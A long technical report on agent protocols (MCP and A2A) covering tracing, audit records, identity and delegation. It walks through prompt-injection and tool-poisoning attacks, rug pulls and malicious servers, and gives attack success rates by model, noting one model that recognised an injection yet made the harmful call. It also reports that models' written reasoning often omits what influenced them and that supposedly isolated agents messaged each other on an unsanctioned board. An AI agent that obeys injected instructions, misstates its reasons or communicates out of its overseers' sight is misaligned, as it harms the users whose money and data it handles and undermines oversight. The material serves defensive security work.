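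A model call's span should include automatic retries, because a span that covers only the successful attempt might show two seconds when the user waited thirty. For a payment, an auditor also needs a separate entry for each attempt, since a single span covering two attempts could hide a double payment.

### Following a call into another program

The company's framework and the bank's MCP server are separate programs. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. To join them, the client has to send its trace ID with the call. The July 2026 version of MCP documents where to put it, shown here without the other required metadata:

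```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {"quote": "Q-118"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-6c1f0e9a84b72d35f0a1c4e8926b7d13-a3d58f20c7e1496b-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `traceparent` value has four parts. The first, `00`, is the version of the format. The second, the long number, is the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole run. The third, the shorter number, identifies the span that made the call, so the server can record its own span as a child. The last, `01`, means that the caller may be recording the trace. If the server passes the trace ID to the systems it calls, a developer can follow the request through all of them in what Model Context Protocol describes as a single span tree.

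Some software already worked this way, including MCP's C# library. MCP fixed the key names because a program that looks for `traceparent` would miss the ID if another program prefixed the name, and the trace would break in two. The MCP specification doesn't require clients to send the key, but if they do, its value must follow the standard format. MCP's *Server Context* explains that the official Ruby library passes the key through unchanged, but the developer has to connect it to a tracing system. A2A runs over HTTP, so its requests can carry the same value in an ordinary header.

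Even when the company and the bank share an ID, the bank will normally keep its spans in its own monitoring system, so the company's tree ends at the call. The ID is still useful in a dispute, because both sides can search their records for it. It doesn't prove who made the call, since the client chooses the ID and anyone who has seen it can copy it.

MCP also reserves a key called `baggage` for the application's own values, such as a department code. Whoever receives the request can read these values, so a developer who puts the $2,000 budget there for internal reports could reveal it to the supplier. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes using baggage for identifiers that authorisation decisions depend on. Baggage is not signed, so a server that relies on it has to trust every program that could have changed it.

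### Finding the step that went wrong

A long run can produce thousands of spans, and developers would like a model to read them and find the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better than going through it step by step for finding the agent, but worse for finding the step.

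*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on identifying both the type of error and its location. Both tests used models that are now more than a year old, and current models probably do better. Even better models will still face the difficulty that several steps may each have been enough to cause the failure, or to prevent it.

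The error may also occur well before the end of the trace, as it usually did in the failed runs Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, so reading only the last few spans often isn't enough.

A developer can test a suspected cause by going back to a checkpoint, correcting the step and running the rest again. The tools have to be simulated, or the rerun will pay the supplier. One success isn't enough evidence, because agents often succeed on a second try without any correction. Paliskara and colleagues found that unchanged reruns of Opus 5 teams succeeded 46% of the time. At that rate, three reruns would all succeed about 10% of the time (0.46³) even if the correction had no effect. The developer should therefore rerun both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times and compare the results.

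### What an audit record needs

A debugging trace of the payment might show that `pay_supplier` ran on Wednesday at 10:12 and succeeded. That doesn't tell an auditor whether the manager agreed to it. A useful audit record would look more like this:

```text
Action       pay_supplier {"quote": "Q-118"}, call_04, attempt 1
Effect       $1,840.00 to SUP-014, account ending 4471, receipt R-5520
User         Office manager, employee 207, company login
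Agent        purchasing-agent 2.3, with its own bank credential
Model        Version requested and version that answered
Tool         Bank server 5.1, fingerprint of the tool definition
Approval     Employee 207, "approve", Wednesday 9 December, 10:12
Shown        Exact text of the approval message, sent Monday
Previous     Fingerprint of the record before this one
```

The record needs the amount and account that the code used as well as the arguments, because Q-118 meant $1,840 on Monday and might mean $1,990 on Wednesday. It also needs the approval message word for word. If the message left out the delivery charge, the manager approved something different from what the agent did, and a record that contains only "approved" wouldn't show the difference. Because an MCP client can answer a server's question automatically, the record should also show whether a logged-in person or software gave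 the approval.

Recording software versions helps explain an agent's decision after the software has changed. For example, if a bank rewrites the description of its `pay_supplier` tool on its own server, the model may use the tool differently. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A company can avoid most of the extra storage by saving each definition once and putting its hash, a short number computed from the text, in later records. The hash changes if anyone edits the definition.

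The last line of the record uses the same technique to protect the log. Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes Wednesday's amount, the fingerprint in the next record no longer matches. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outside auditor or store it somewhere else that the log's administrators can't change. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

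Fingerprints can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. One defence is to log each payment before and after it is made, so that a crash in between leaves an unmatched entry for somebody to check. The company can also compare its log with the bank's statement.

Tracing systems often discard data on purpose. OpenTelemetry specifies that certain attributes should be set at the start of a span so that a sampler can use them to decide which traces to keep. If a company keeps a random 1% of its traces, it can still estimate average speed well, but the trace of any given payment has a 99% chance of being missing. Companies therefore need to store audit records separately, without sampling, for as long as their legal duties require.

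MCP and A2A require very little recording or auditing of agents' actions. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compared MCP, A2A and two other agent protocols and found that none requires a comprehensive audit trail. The paper predates MCP's July revision, which still recommends logging rather than requiring it. The table compares the rules in MCP and A2A with OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents.

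| Part of the record | MCP | A2A | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of actions | Client SHOULD keep one | None | Defines a format only |
| User's identity | None | None | No field among those for agent spans |
| Agent's identity | Client SHOULD send its name and version, unverified | Agent Card gives the remote agent's name and version | ID, name and version, if available |
| Exact arguments | None | None | Optional, off by default |
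| Approval and what the approver saw | None | None | None |
| Model version | None | None | Requested version if available, actual version recommended |
| Tool version | Server SHOULD send its own version, unverified | None | Tool definitions optional, off by default |
| Protection against alteration | None | None | None |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has a single line recommending that clients should log tool usage for audit purposes, and it doesn't list what the log should contain. MCP's Logging feature, now deprecated, would be a poor place for an audit record. Servers send log messages only if the client asks for them, and Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids personal information in them, which would rule out the name of a manager who approved a payment.

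For approvals, Kube Agentic Networking proposes a field that records whether a policy check allowed or denied an action, and another that marks decisions made by a built-in default instead of a rule somebody wrote. This would help an auditor tell whether the company had permitted an action or nobody had set a rule for it. Neither field would record what a human approver saw.

### Where the record stops

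The purchasing agent's trace shows that task-7f3 produced a quote of $1,840, but not how the supplier's agent arrived at that price, because A2A keeps the remote agent's work hidden. A buyer that needs to know must agree with the supplier in advance on which records the supplier will keep and when it will share them. Eon had a milder form of this problem even among its own agents.

Some companies record traffic at a gateway, a program that the agents' requests pass through, so developers don't have to change each agent. Wang, whose company sells such a gateway, points out that it can't record planning, the use of local tools or any calls that bypass it. For example, if an agent has a command line and pays through a script, the gateway may have no record of the payment.

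A bridge between protocols can also leave a gap in the audit trail. Suppose the supplier offers an MCP tool called `request_quote`, and a bridge turns each call into an A2A task for another company's agent. MCP recommends that the client log the call, but neither standard requires the bridge to record which call became which task. A bridge that follows both standards can therefore leave an auditor with two logs and no way to match them. The bridge's developer should store the MCP request's trace ID with the A2A task ID.

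Privacy settings also remove information. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, model outputs and tool arguments unless the developer chooses to record them. Holloran gives good reasons for this, including that prompts contain personal data and that a monitoring vendor may have looser access controls than the company's own database. With the default setting, however, the trace would show that the agent called `pay_supplier` but not which quote it paid. A company can keep the full content in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference to it in the trace.

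A model's explanation of its action may leave out the real reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined this by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a statement like "I chose SUP-014 because it was cheapest" still isn't proof of the reason. An auditor can check the recorded price quotes to see whether SUP-014 was cheapest, and the supplier's full reply to see whether it contained an instruction to choose SUP-014.

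Even a complete log of agents' official channels can miss messages they send each other elsewhere. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board.

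## Attacks through tools, servers and their descriptions

A trace may show that SUP-014's reply contained an instruction to pay a different account, but the money has gone by the time an auditor reads the trace. This kind of prompt injection can work because the supplier's reply sits in the same context as the manager's request. The framework labels each part, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool's results, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat the reply purely as data. Databases separate commands from data more firmly. A program can send a query separately from its values, and the database never runs those values as commands.

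The framework then executes the model's calls with the company's permissions. The person who wrote the supplier's reply has no access to the company's bank account, but the purchasing agent does. If the model follows the instructions in the reply, the bank receives a well-formed call from a properly logged-in customer. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into using permissions the outsider doesn't have.

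Such an attack needs text that an outsider can write and a tool that can do something the outsider wants, such as paying money or sending files out. Each MCP server a company connects may supply the text or the tool.

### Where the hostile text comes from

An outsider can plant instructions in any source the agent reads. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes how the researchers put instructions in a GitHub issue, a note about a software project. An agent that read the issue revealed information about the user's other repositories, including private ones. GitHub's server was not malicious and only carried out the agent's requests. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their tool results, but there is no way for a server to identify which sentences in an issue a model will treat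 as instructions.

A malicious server can influence the model more directly, because the host puts its tool descriptions into the context before the first call. In tool poisoning, a tool's description also contains instructions for the model. Suppose the company adds a free currency converter whose description includes an instruction to mention the buyer's budget in every message to a supplier. The model may follow that instruction without ever calling the converter. MCP's separation of servers doesn't prevent this, because text from all of them ends up in the same context.

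The server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which is known as a rug pull. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes a demonstration that combined these methods. Researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, which the malicious server couldn't have accessed directly.

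Tool names are another weak point. According to the NSA, if two servers offer a tool called `pay_supplier`, some clients choose between them unpredictably, so the call may go to the wrong server.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tried 45 attacks on 18 models from 22 to 24 July 2026. They ran each model in eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. Every agent got a harmless request, five legitimate tools for files and web requests, a folder with a planted secret, and a connection to a malicious server. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the kind of call the attacker wanted or contacted a server the researchers had set up to receive stolen data.

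The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 tests with a result. The secret itself reached the attacker in 255 tests, or 2.8%. This probably underestimates real leaks, because about half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which in this experiment only recorded the call. A real attacker would also have kept whatever the call contained.

Success rates varied enormously between models:

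| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, ran 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The July results don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Resistance seems to depend more on what a company trains its models to resist than on how capable they are.

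The low rates at the top of the table may understate the risk from real attackers. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same attacks on every model and built them from published techniques, which the models may have seen in training. A real attacker can adjust the wording until something works. The paper cites AdapTools, a system that adapts its attacks and succeeds 2.13 times as often as fixed ones. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

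The study gives no separate rate for instructions hidden in tool results. Anthropic's 0.09% rate for prompt injection against its latest models can't be used instead, because it comes from a different set of attacks.

The frameworks provided little deliberate protection. None of them checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and nine of the twelve configurations had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models. Individual models varied more across these nine configurations. The gap between the best and worst configuration was about 10 percentage points for a typical model and 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other frameworks lowered the success rate unintentionally. Pydantic AI (16.6%) will not load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the 45 attacks before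 the model ran. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, although the models still requested it.

Better models don't help against every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested WebMCP, a variant of MCP for browsers, and found that attacks on tool registration worked about as well against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as against models a generation or more older. This makes sense if the attacker replaces a tool before the model chooses it, because nothing in its input then looks suspicious.

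### Malicious packages and the local transport

A malicious local MCP server can do harm without manipulating the model, because the host runs it as an ordinary program with the user's permissions. It can copy files before the model reads anything. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a test entry that OX submitted as a stand-in for a malicious server. This suggests that the registries checked very little, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed such a server.

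A host's configuration contains a command meant to start a local server. OX's main finding, published in April 2026, is that Anthropic's MCP libraries run this command without checking that it starts an MCP server. Anyone who can write to the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine. OX found products with web forms that let people run commands this way, in some cases without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, an injected instruction could do so without any click from the user. OX ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten affected products, three of which had a fix.

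The company also estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable and mentions 150 million downloads. The six platforms are better evidence that the problem is real, since the estimate is an upper bound and the number of downloads is not the number of machines.

According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, declined to change the protocol, and considered input cleaning the developer's job. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes similar replies from other projects. The reply from FastMCP, a library for building servers, was that the transport starts a program "by design". Anthropic did change its security notes after OX's first report, and they now recommend using such adapters "with caution".

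Anthropic's position is reasonable for a program on one person's computer, where somebody who can edit the configuration can usually run commands anyway. It is much weaker for a web application that fills in the same setting from a stranger's input. OX wants the libraries to run only commands on an allowlist, which would protect products whose developers never considered the danger. But one of the flaws OX reports bypasses an allowlist through the arguments of `npx`, a program that downloads and runs packages, so the allowlist has to restrict arguments as well as programs.

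Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* partly addresses this by requiring clients that install local servers with one click to show the complete command and get the user's approval. Such a prompt is a weak safeguard on its own, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers rejected.

### Servers open to anyone

Some attackers don't need an agent either, because the server is on the public internet without a login. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses by 28 April 2026, and over 21,000 services by 6 May. It had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that another company, Bitsight, counted roughly 1,000 in December, but comparing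 the two companies' counts wouldn't give a growth rate.

Censys requested a list of what each service offered and sorted the results by tool name. It found 1,056 services for querying databases and 687 for controlling a computer, including about 90 tools with names such as `run_command`. Only nine appeared to process payments.

Censys never ran any of these tools, so it is unknown how many would have worked. A server can show its tool list to everyone but require a password to run the tools. Some of the services were probably experiments or traps. One had a name that suggested a company's production system and listed what looked like secret keys, and Censys thinks it was most likely bait for attackers. A survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite gives a better idea of the proportion of servers left open. It found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had no authentication.

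### What the July 2026 revision changed

In older versions of MCP, an attacker who stole a session ID could pose as the client it belonged to. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, count the removal of sessions as a security gain. They also welcome the rule that a server can question the user only while it is handling a request, which stops it from sending unsolicited prompts. Without sessions, however, servers and gateways have to check every request instead of checking once at the start.

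Servers can't rely on everything a request contains. A client can put anything in the `_meta` field, including a claim to be an administrator. It can also use the Tasks extension to start a resource-intensive job with one request and then disconnect, so servers need a limit for each user.

Prompt injection can expose handles because they appear in the conversation, whereas the old session ID travelled in a header that the model never received. For example, an injected instruction can ask the agent to repeat the order number `ord_a1b2c3` to a supplier. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, describes a handle that someone reads or plants in this way as a valid credential. That is true only if the server accepts the handle as proof of who is calling, which Model Context Protocol forbids. Servers should store each order under the user's identity as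 well as its number, so that a stolen number is useless to anyone else. A server without a login can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. For such servers, the specification suggests making handles random and short-lived.

Planted handles are harder to detect. Suppose the supplier's reply mentions a different order number, and the agent adds 40 chargers to that order. The server can refuse if the order belongs to another customer, but if it is one of the company's own, the request looks like any other change by an authorised user. The host would have to check that the number came from `create_order` in the same run.

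MCP Apps, the extension that lets servers provide an interface, is exposed to an old web problem. If a server stores a supplier's text and displays it without cleaning it, a script hidden in the text can run in the interface. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the sandboxed frame stops the script from taking over the whole application. The script can still read what the interface shows or display a fake form that asks for a password. It could also change the amount on a payment request, so the host should display the approval message itself rather than leave it to the server's interface.

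### What each defence stops

The NSA's guidance recommends most of the usual technical defences, along with choosing maintained servers, keeping logs, installing security updates and scanning the company's network for forgotten servers. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't include tests of how much any measure reduces successful attacks. The agency wrote it for the November 2025 version of MCP, so its advice on protecting sessions now applies to handles and individual requests.

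**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. If `pay_supplier` accepts only a quote number, the supplier's reply can't redirect the money to another account, even if it misleads the model. This would also have limited the GitHub attack, since an agent with access to one repository can't reveal the contents of the others. An agent can still misuse the permissions it has. The reply could still lead it to choose SUP-014, or to reveal the budget through `ask_supplier`, which accepts free text. Much less information could leak through `get_quote`, which has fields only for a supplier, an item and a quantity. Least privilege makes more work for developers, who have to build narrow tools, and interrupts users more often, when a task needs an extra permission.

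**Sandboxes** restrict the files and network addresses that a program can reach. They are the main protection against a malicious package, which would otherwise have free access to the user's computer. They don't stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier, because the payment goes through a connection that the sandbox has to allow. A company also can't sandbox a server that runs on someone else's machines. Tight restrictions can break legitimate tools, and developers then have to work out which files and addresses each tool needs.

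**Pinning tool definitions** stops rug pulls. The host stores a fingerprint of every tool definition at approval and blocks the tool if the fingerprint changes. None of the twelve configurations in Shaikh and Montaruli's study did this, although it requires little computing. A signature also proves who published the definition, so the client can refuse unknown publishers. Neither measure detects a description that was malicious from the start, or a remote server whose code changes while its description stays the same. Users also have to review every legitimate update, which adds to approval fatigue.

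**Gateways** apply one set of rules to all of a company's agents. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* is a design for one that intercepts tool calls, limits their rate, scans the responses and flags changed tool definitions. If one of its parts fails, it denies the call. A gateway could let the purchasing agent pay suppliers and block every other agent from doing so. It would still allow a valid payment for an overpriced quote, and it misses calls that bypass it. A failure can stop every agent, and the gateway becomes a valuable target because so much private data passes through it. Microsoft's document gives no test results, and the NSA advises caution with such products because they are still maturing.

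**Injection filters** look for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple filter that searches tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only named another tool, as helpful descriptions often do. At that rate, a host with ten typical servers and 92 tools would get about seven false alarms. The filter missed attacks that used another language, looked like a company policy, or arrived in a tool result. The paper also mentions MindGuard, which examines the model's attention and was right in 94–99% of the cases it flagged. But MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't get when they use a model through a provider's API.

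An automated reviewer is also a kind of filter, but it checks the action an agent is about to take instead of the text that influenced the agent.

**Separating untrusted text from decisions** is the most thorough defense. In one such design, a model plans the purchase from the manager's request alone, before contacting any supplier: get six quotes, pick the cheapest that arrives by Friday, and pay if the total is at most $2,000. A second model, with no tools, reads the replies and fills in a price and a date for each. Ordinary code checks those values and carries out the plan. An instruction in a reply can make the second model report a wrong price, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

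This design gives up much of what makes an agent useful. Like a fixed script, the plan has no step for a supplier that sells only in boxes of 25, and letting the reply change the plan would restore the vulnerability. The design also needs trustworthy tool descriptions, because the planning model reads them. The trade-off is worthwhile for the chargers, but not for a programmer's agent that has to read an error message and decide what to do next. Shaikh and Montaruli point to formal work on related ways of restricting what agents can do, but note that nobody had built it for MCP.

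Such designs would be easier to build if every result carried a reliable label showing where its content came from. MCP's existing labels, such as "read-only", describe tools rather than results, and they are only as reliable as the server. The defaults are cautious, since a tool without labels counts as possibly destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A proposal for labels on trust and sensitivity was still an MCP draft in spring 2026.

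For the purchasing agent, the narrow payment tool is the first thing to build. It is cheap, works with any model, and restricts the action that could do the most damage. A text filter is more useful for detecting attacks than for blocking them.

### Whether the protocol is at fault

OX wants Anthropic to fix the local transport at the source. SecurityWeek quotes OX's complaint that MCP "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". An individual draft submitted to the IETF goes further, stating that the specification has no normative security requirements. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the MCP specification says servers MUST validate inputs and control access. But it doesn't define what counts as adequate validation or access control, and its login framework is optional.

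The companies that build on MCP mostly place the responsibility elsewhere. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP libraries answered that the protection against rug pulls is "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft (for AutoGen) and deepset (for Haystack) treated MCP servers as software the user has already decided to trust, though deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

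That assumption is reasonable for a bank's server that the company uses under contract, but much less so for a currency converter from a public registry, especially if most registries will list nearly anything. If every layer leaves the checking of descriptions to the next, the model is the only defence, with a failure rate between 0.4% and 49.7%.

An agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection even without MCP, and no specification can make a model ignore a persuasive sentence. Some of the other failures are flaws in particular products. Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted unverified input that let attackers run code on the developer's machine. Leaving a database server open to the internet is the operator's mistake, though a protocol that required a login would help prevent it.

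The protocol's maintainers could do more about rules that software can check. According to the NSA, MCP's documentation states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", but the maintainers can still make a rule mandatory and test for compliance. For example, they could require hosts to ask the user again whenever a tool definition changes, and use a test server that changes a definition to check whether hosts do so. The project already has a suite of conformance tests, and under a policy announced with the July revision, the maintainers won't finalise a change to the standard until the suite covers it.

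## Identity and authority when tasks are passed along a chain

A bank that receives a call to `pay_supplier` needs to know who is calling, for whom, and with what permission. In the charger purchase, the purchasing agent is calling for the office manager, with permission to make one payment of up to $2,000. Knowing one of these facts doesn't establish the others. A thief with a stolen password has the necessary permission but isn't the authorized caller, and a prompt injection can make the purchasing agent do something the manager never wanted. All three become harder to establish when the purchasing agent passes work to another company's agent, which may pass part of it on again.

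### How MCP ties a token to one server

MCP handles logins with OAuth, a widely used system that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The application gets an access token, a string that it sends with every request. An authorization server issues the tokens, and the MCP server accepts or rejects them. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.

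Suppose the purchasing agent's host has never used the bank's MCP server before. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the login, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document listing the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The client picks one of them, reads its settings and records its official name, the issuer.
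3. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where the authorization server can read its details.
4. The client opens a login page in the manager's browser. The request names the bank's MCP server in a field called `resource`, and includes a hash of a secret that the client has just generated.
5. The manager logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends back a short code and, in most cases, its issuer name.
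6. The client compares this name with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the secret for a token.
7. The client sends the token with every call, and the bank's server checks that the token names it as the recipient.

The last check matters because the host also sends tokens to other servers. Without it, the operator of a free currency converter could take the token it receives from the host and try it at the bank, which might accept it if both servers trust the same authorization server. For the same reason, the bank's MCP server can't forward the manager's token if it needs to call a separate payment system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the bank's server to use a different token for that system.

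The comparison in step 6 became mandatory in July 2026. It prevents mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Model Context Protocol describes these attacks as more of a problem in MCP because one client often connects to many servers. But authorization servers don't have to include their name in the response, and the client may continue without it if the server it chose never announced that it sends one. A malicious server has no reason to announce this, so the check protects the manager only if the bank's authorization server includes its name. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future revision.

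*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as applying established OAuth practice to MCP. Companies can therefore reuse login systems they already run.

But OAuth establishes only roughly which agent is acting and what the manager has authorized. Dissanayaka points out that a client's web address identifies the application, not a particular running agent. If an orchestrator and its subagent use the same client, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment. The manager consents only once, when logging in, and the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Finally, tokens express permissions as scopes. Unless the bank defines narrower ones, a scope such as `payments:write` allows payments of any amount to any supplier.

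Tokens also tend to accumulate scopes. If the agent has a token for reading balances and tries to pay, the server can refuse and name the required scope. The client should then request a token with both the old scopes and the new one. This avoids repeated logins, but the agent keeps its permission to pay after the payment, at least until the token expires.

### How A2A identifies callers one hop at a time

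A2A's approach to identity and permissions works well between two agents. A2A carries identity in a token in the HTTP header, and its messages and tasks have no field for the person behind the request. But it requires the remote agent to check permissions on every task operation, so, as AGNTCY notes, a client that asks for a list of tasks receives only those it is allowed to see.

Now suppose the supplier's agent hires a courier's shipping agent to deliver the chargers. Each agent can identify only the one that contacted it:

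| Request | Caller the receiver can identify | Party the protocol doesn't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The manager | None |
| Purchasing agent to supplier's agent | The buyer's company | The manager |
| Supplier's agent to shipping agent | The supplier | The buyer and the manager |

The shipping agent has to book a slot at the office's loading dock, and the booking system belongs to the buyer. It therefore puts its task into the "authorization required" state, and the request passes up the chain until the manager gets this message:

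```text
Access to the loading-dock booking system is required to continue.
```

The request appears to come from the purchasing agent, but it might have started with the courier, the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's agent. The message could mention the courier by name, but it is free text that the supplier's agent could have written itself. The booking system can't help the manager decide, because A2A doesn't give it any information about the chain either.

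Suppose the manager grants access anyway and the token travels back down the chain. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever has it, so the supplier's agent can keep a copy and use it next month. A2A recommends sending sensitive credentials by a separate route, but the sender still has to know which agent should get them, and the protocol doesn't identify the agent that asked.

### Permissions that must not grow

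One rule limits the damage in a chain by allowing an agent to pass on only permissions that it has. Zheng and Zhang call this delegation monotonicity, meaning that the set of permissions agent A delegates to agent B must be a subset (⊆) of A's own set.

Take three permissions in the buyer's systems: reading the delivery address, booking the dock, and paying.

```text
Purchasing agent has       {address, dock, pay}
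Supplier's agent receives  {address, dock}
Shipping agent receives    {dock}

{dock} ⊆ {address, dock} ⊆ {address, dock, pay}
```

Every step follows the rule, so no agent further down the chain can do more than the purchasing agent could. But if the supplier's agent gave the shipping agent {dock, pay}, it would break the rule, because the supplier's agent never had permission to pay. Someone has to check every step, because comparing {dock, pay} only with the purchasing agent's {address, dock, pay} would miss the violation, since the first set is a subset of the second.

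An agent can claim a permission it was never given. For example, the supplier's agent might tell another system that the buyer has authorised a payment, and the system might accept this because the supplier's own login is valid. The agent might also have received a token that permits more than its task required.

The rule doesn't prevent duplicate spending, since two subagents that may each pay up to $2,000 both satisfy it.

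Zheng and Zhang's formal version compares what an agent delegates with the permissions it had originally. Read literally, this would stop the supplier's agent from passing on dock access that it had received from the purchasing agent, even though the delivery depends on it. A usable rule has to let an agent delegate permissions that it received together with the right to pass them on. Neither MCP nor A2A enforces any version of the rule, and an A2A task doesn't contain a list of permissions that software could compare.

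### What A2ABreak found in the A2A specification

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published a systematic search for gaps of this kind in A2A 1.0. Their method, A2ABreak, first turns the specification into a map of the states an exchange can be in and the transitions between them. Language models extracted 929 formal statements from the text in two passes, one for definitions and one for sentences containing words such as MUST and SHOULD. Only 283 of these statements described states or transitions. Removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions, covering the whole exchange from fetching an Agent Card to finishing a task.

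A model then searched the map for places where a check was missing. Each candidate attack had to follow transitions on the map, and an automated step looked for any rule that would block it. In five runs, the models proposed 17 different attacks and the automated step accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand, removed one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevented, and confirmed the other 11. Excluding the duplicate, the method's precision was 73.3% (11 of 15).

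The map seems to have made the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks when given only the specification, and the same checks rejected all of them.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification contains, so the score adds little to the precision figure. In a separate test on 14 other protocols, the method recovered 210 of 297 known transitions, so it may well have missed parts of A2A too.

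The analysis assumes that every party, including the attacker, follows all of A2A's mandatory and recommended rules and turns on every optional safeguard. A company therefore can't fix these weaknesses just by following the specification more carefully. But the assumption leaves out attacks on companies that skip the optional protections, and those attacks may be more common. The paper is based on the specification's text and didn't involve attacking real services, so it doesn't show how many services are vulnerable. Any of them may have added protections that A2A doesn't require.

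The A2A specification ties a task to the client that created it, but has no such rule for a `contextId`, which can give access to earlier conversations. If a buyer's conversations with a supplier's agent have the context ID `ctx-52`, another customer who learns that ID could start a task in the same context and ask for "the same terms as last time". The reply might reveal the buyer's contract prices. The customer could also add a false instruction, such as a new delivery address, which would affect the buyer's next order.

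Lotfi and colleagues propose recording who created each context and rejecting anyone the owner hasn't admitted. MCP servers should check handles in a similar way. Some A2A products already include this kind of check. MuleSoft, for example, stores an agent's conversational memory under the identity of the logged-in caller.

When a task passes through several agents, the original user's identity can be lost, and a malicious agent in the middle of the chain can exploit this. The researchers want A2A to carry a signed record of the original user and every agent in between, and to require that record whenever an agent asks for authorization.

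**Unproved skill claims.** A courier's Agent Card might list "licensed customs broker" as a skill. A purchasing agent could choose the courier for that reason and send it confidential invoices, although nobody has verified the licence. Signing the card doesn't solve this, because a signature only shows who published the claim. It doesn't reliably show even that if the client accepts whatever public key address the card supplies, since an impostor can sign a false card and include the address of a matching key. The researchers therefore want clients to choose in advance which certifiers they trust and to require signed proof of a skill before sending sensitive tasks.

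The other eight confirmed weaknesses include update streams that can continue after the client loses permission to see them, agents that wait for each other forever, and paused tasks with no time limit.

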